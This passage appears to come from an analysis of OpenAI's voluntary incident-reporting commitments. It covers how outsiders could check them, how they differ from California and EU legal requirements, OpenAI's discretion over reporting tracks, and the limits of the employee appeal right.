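The commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check some of them, for instance by comparing the date of an incident with the date of its report. They are also voluntary, unlike the legal requirements in California and the European Union that OpenAI (2026) addressed in a separate framework that May. OpenAI chooses the track for each case, and the slowest track has no fixed deadline. The right to appeal covers decisions about what to publish, so an employee who felt uneasy about an upcoming release, as the GPT-4o testers did, would need a similar way to challenge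 the launch.
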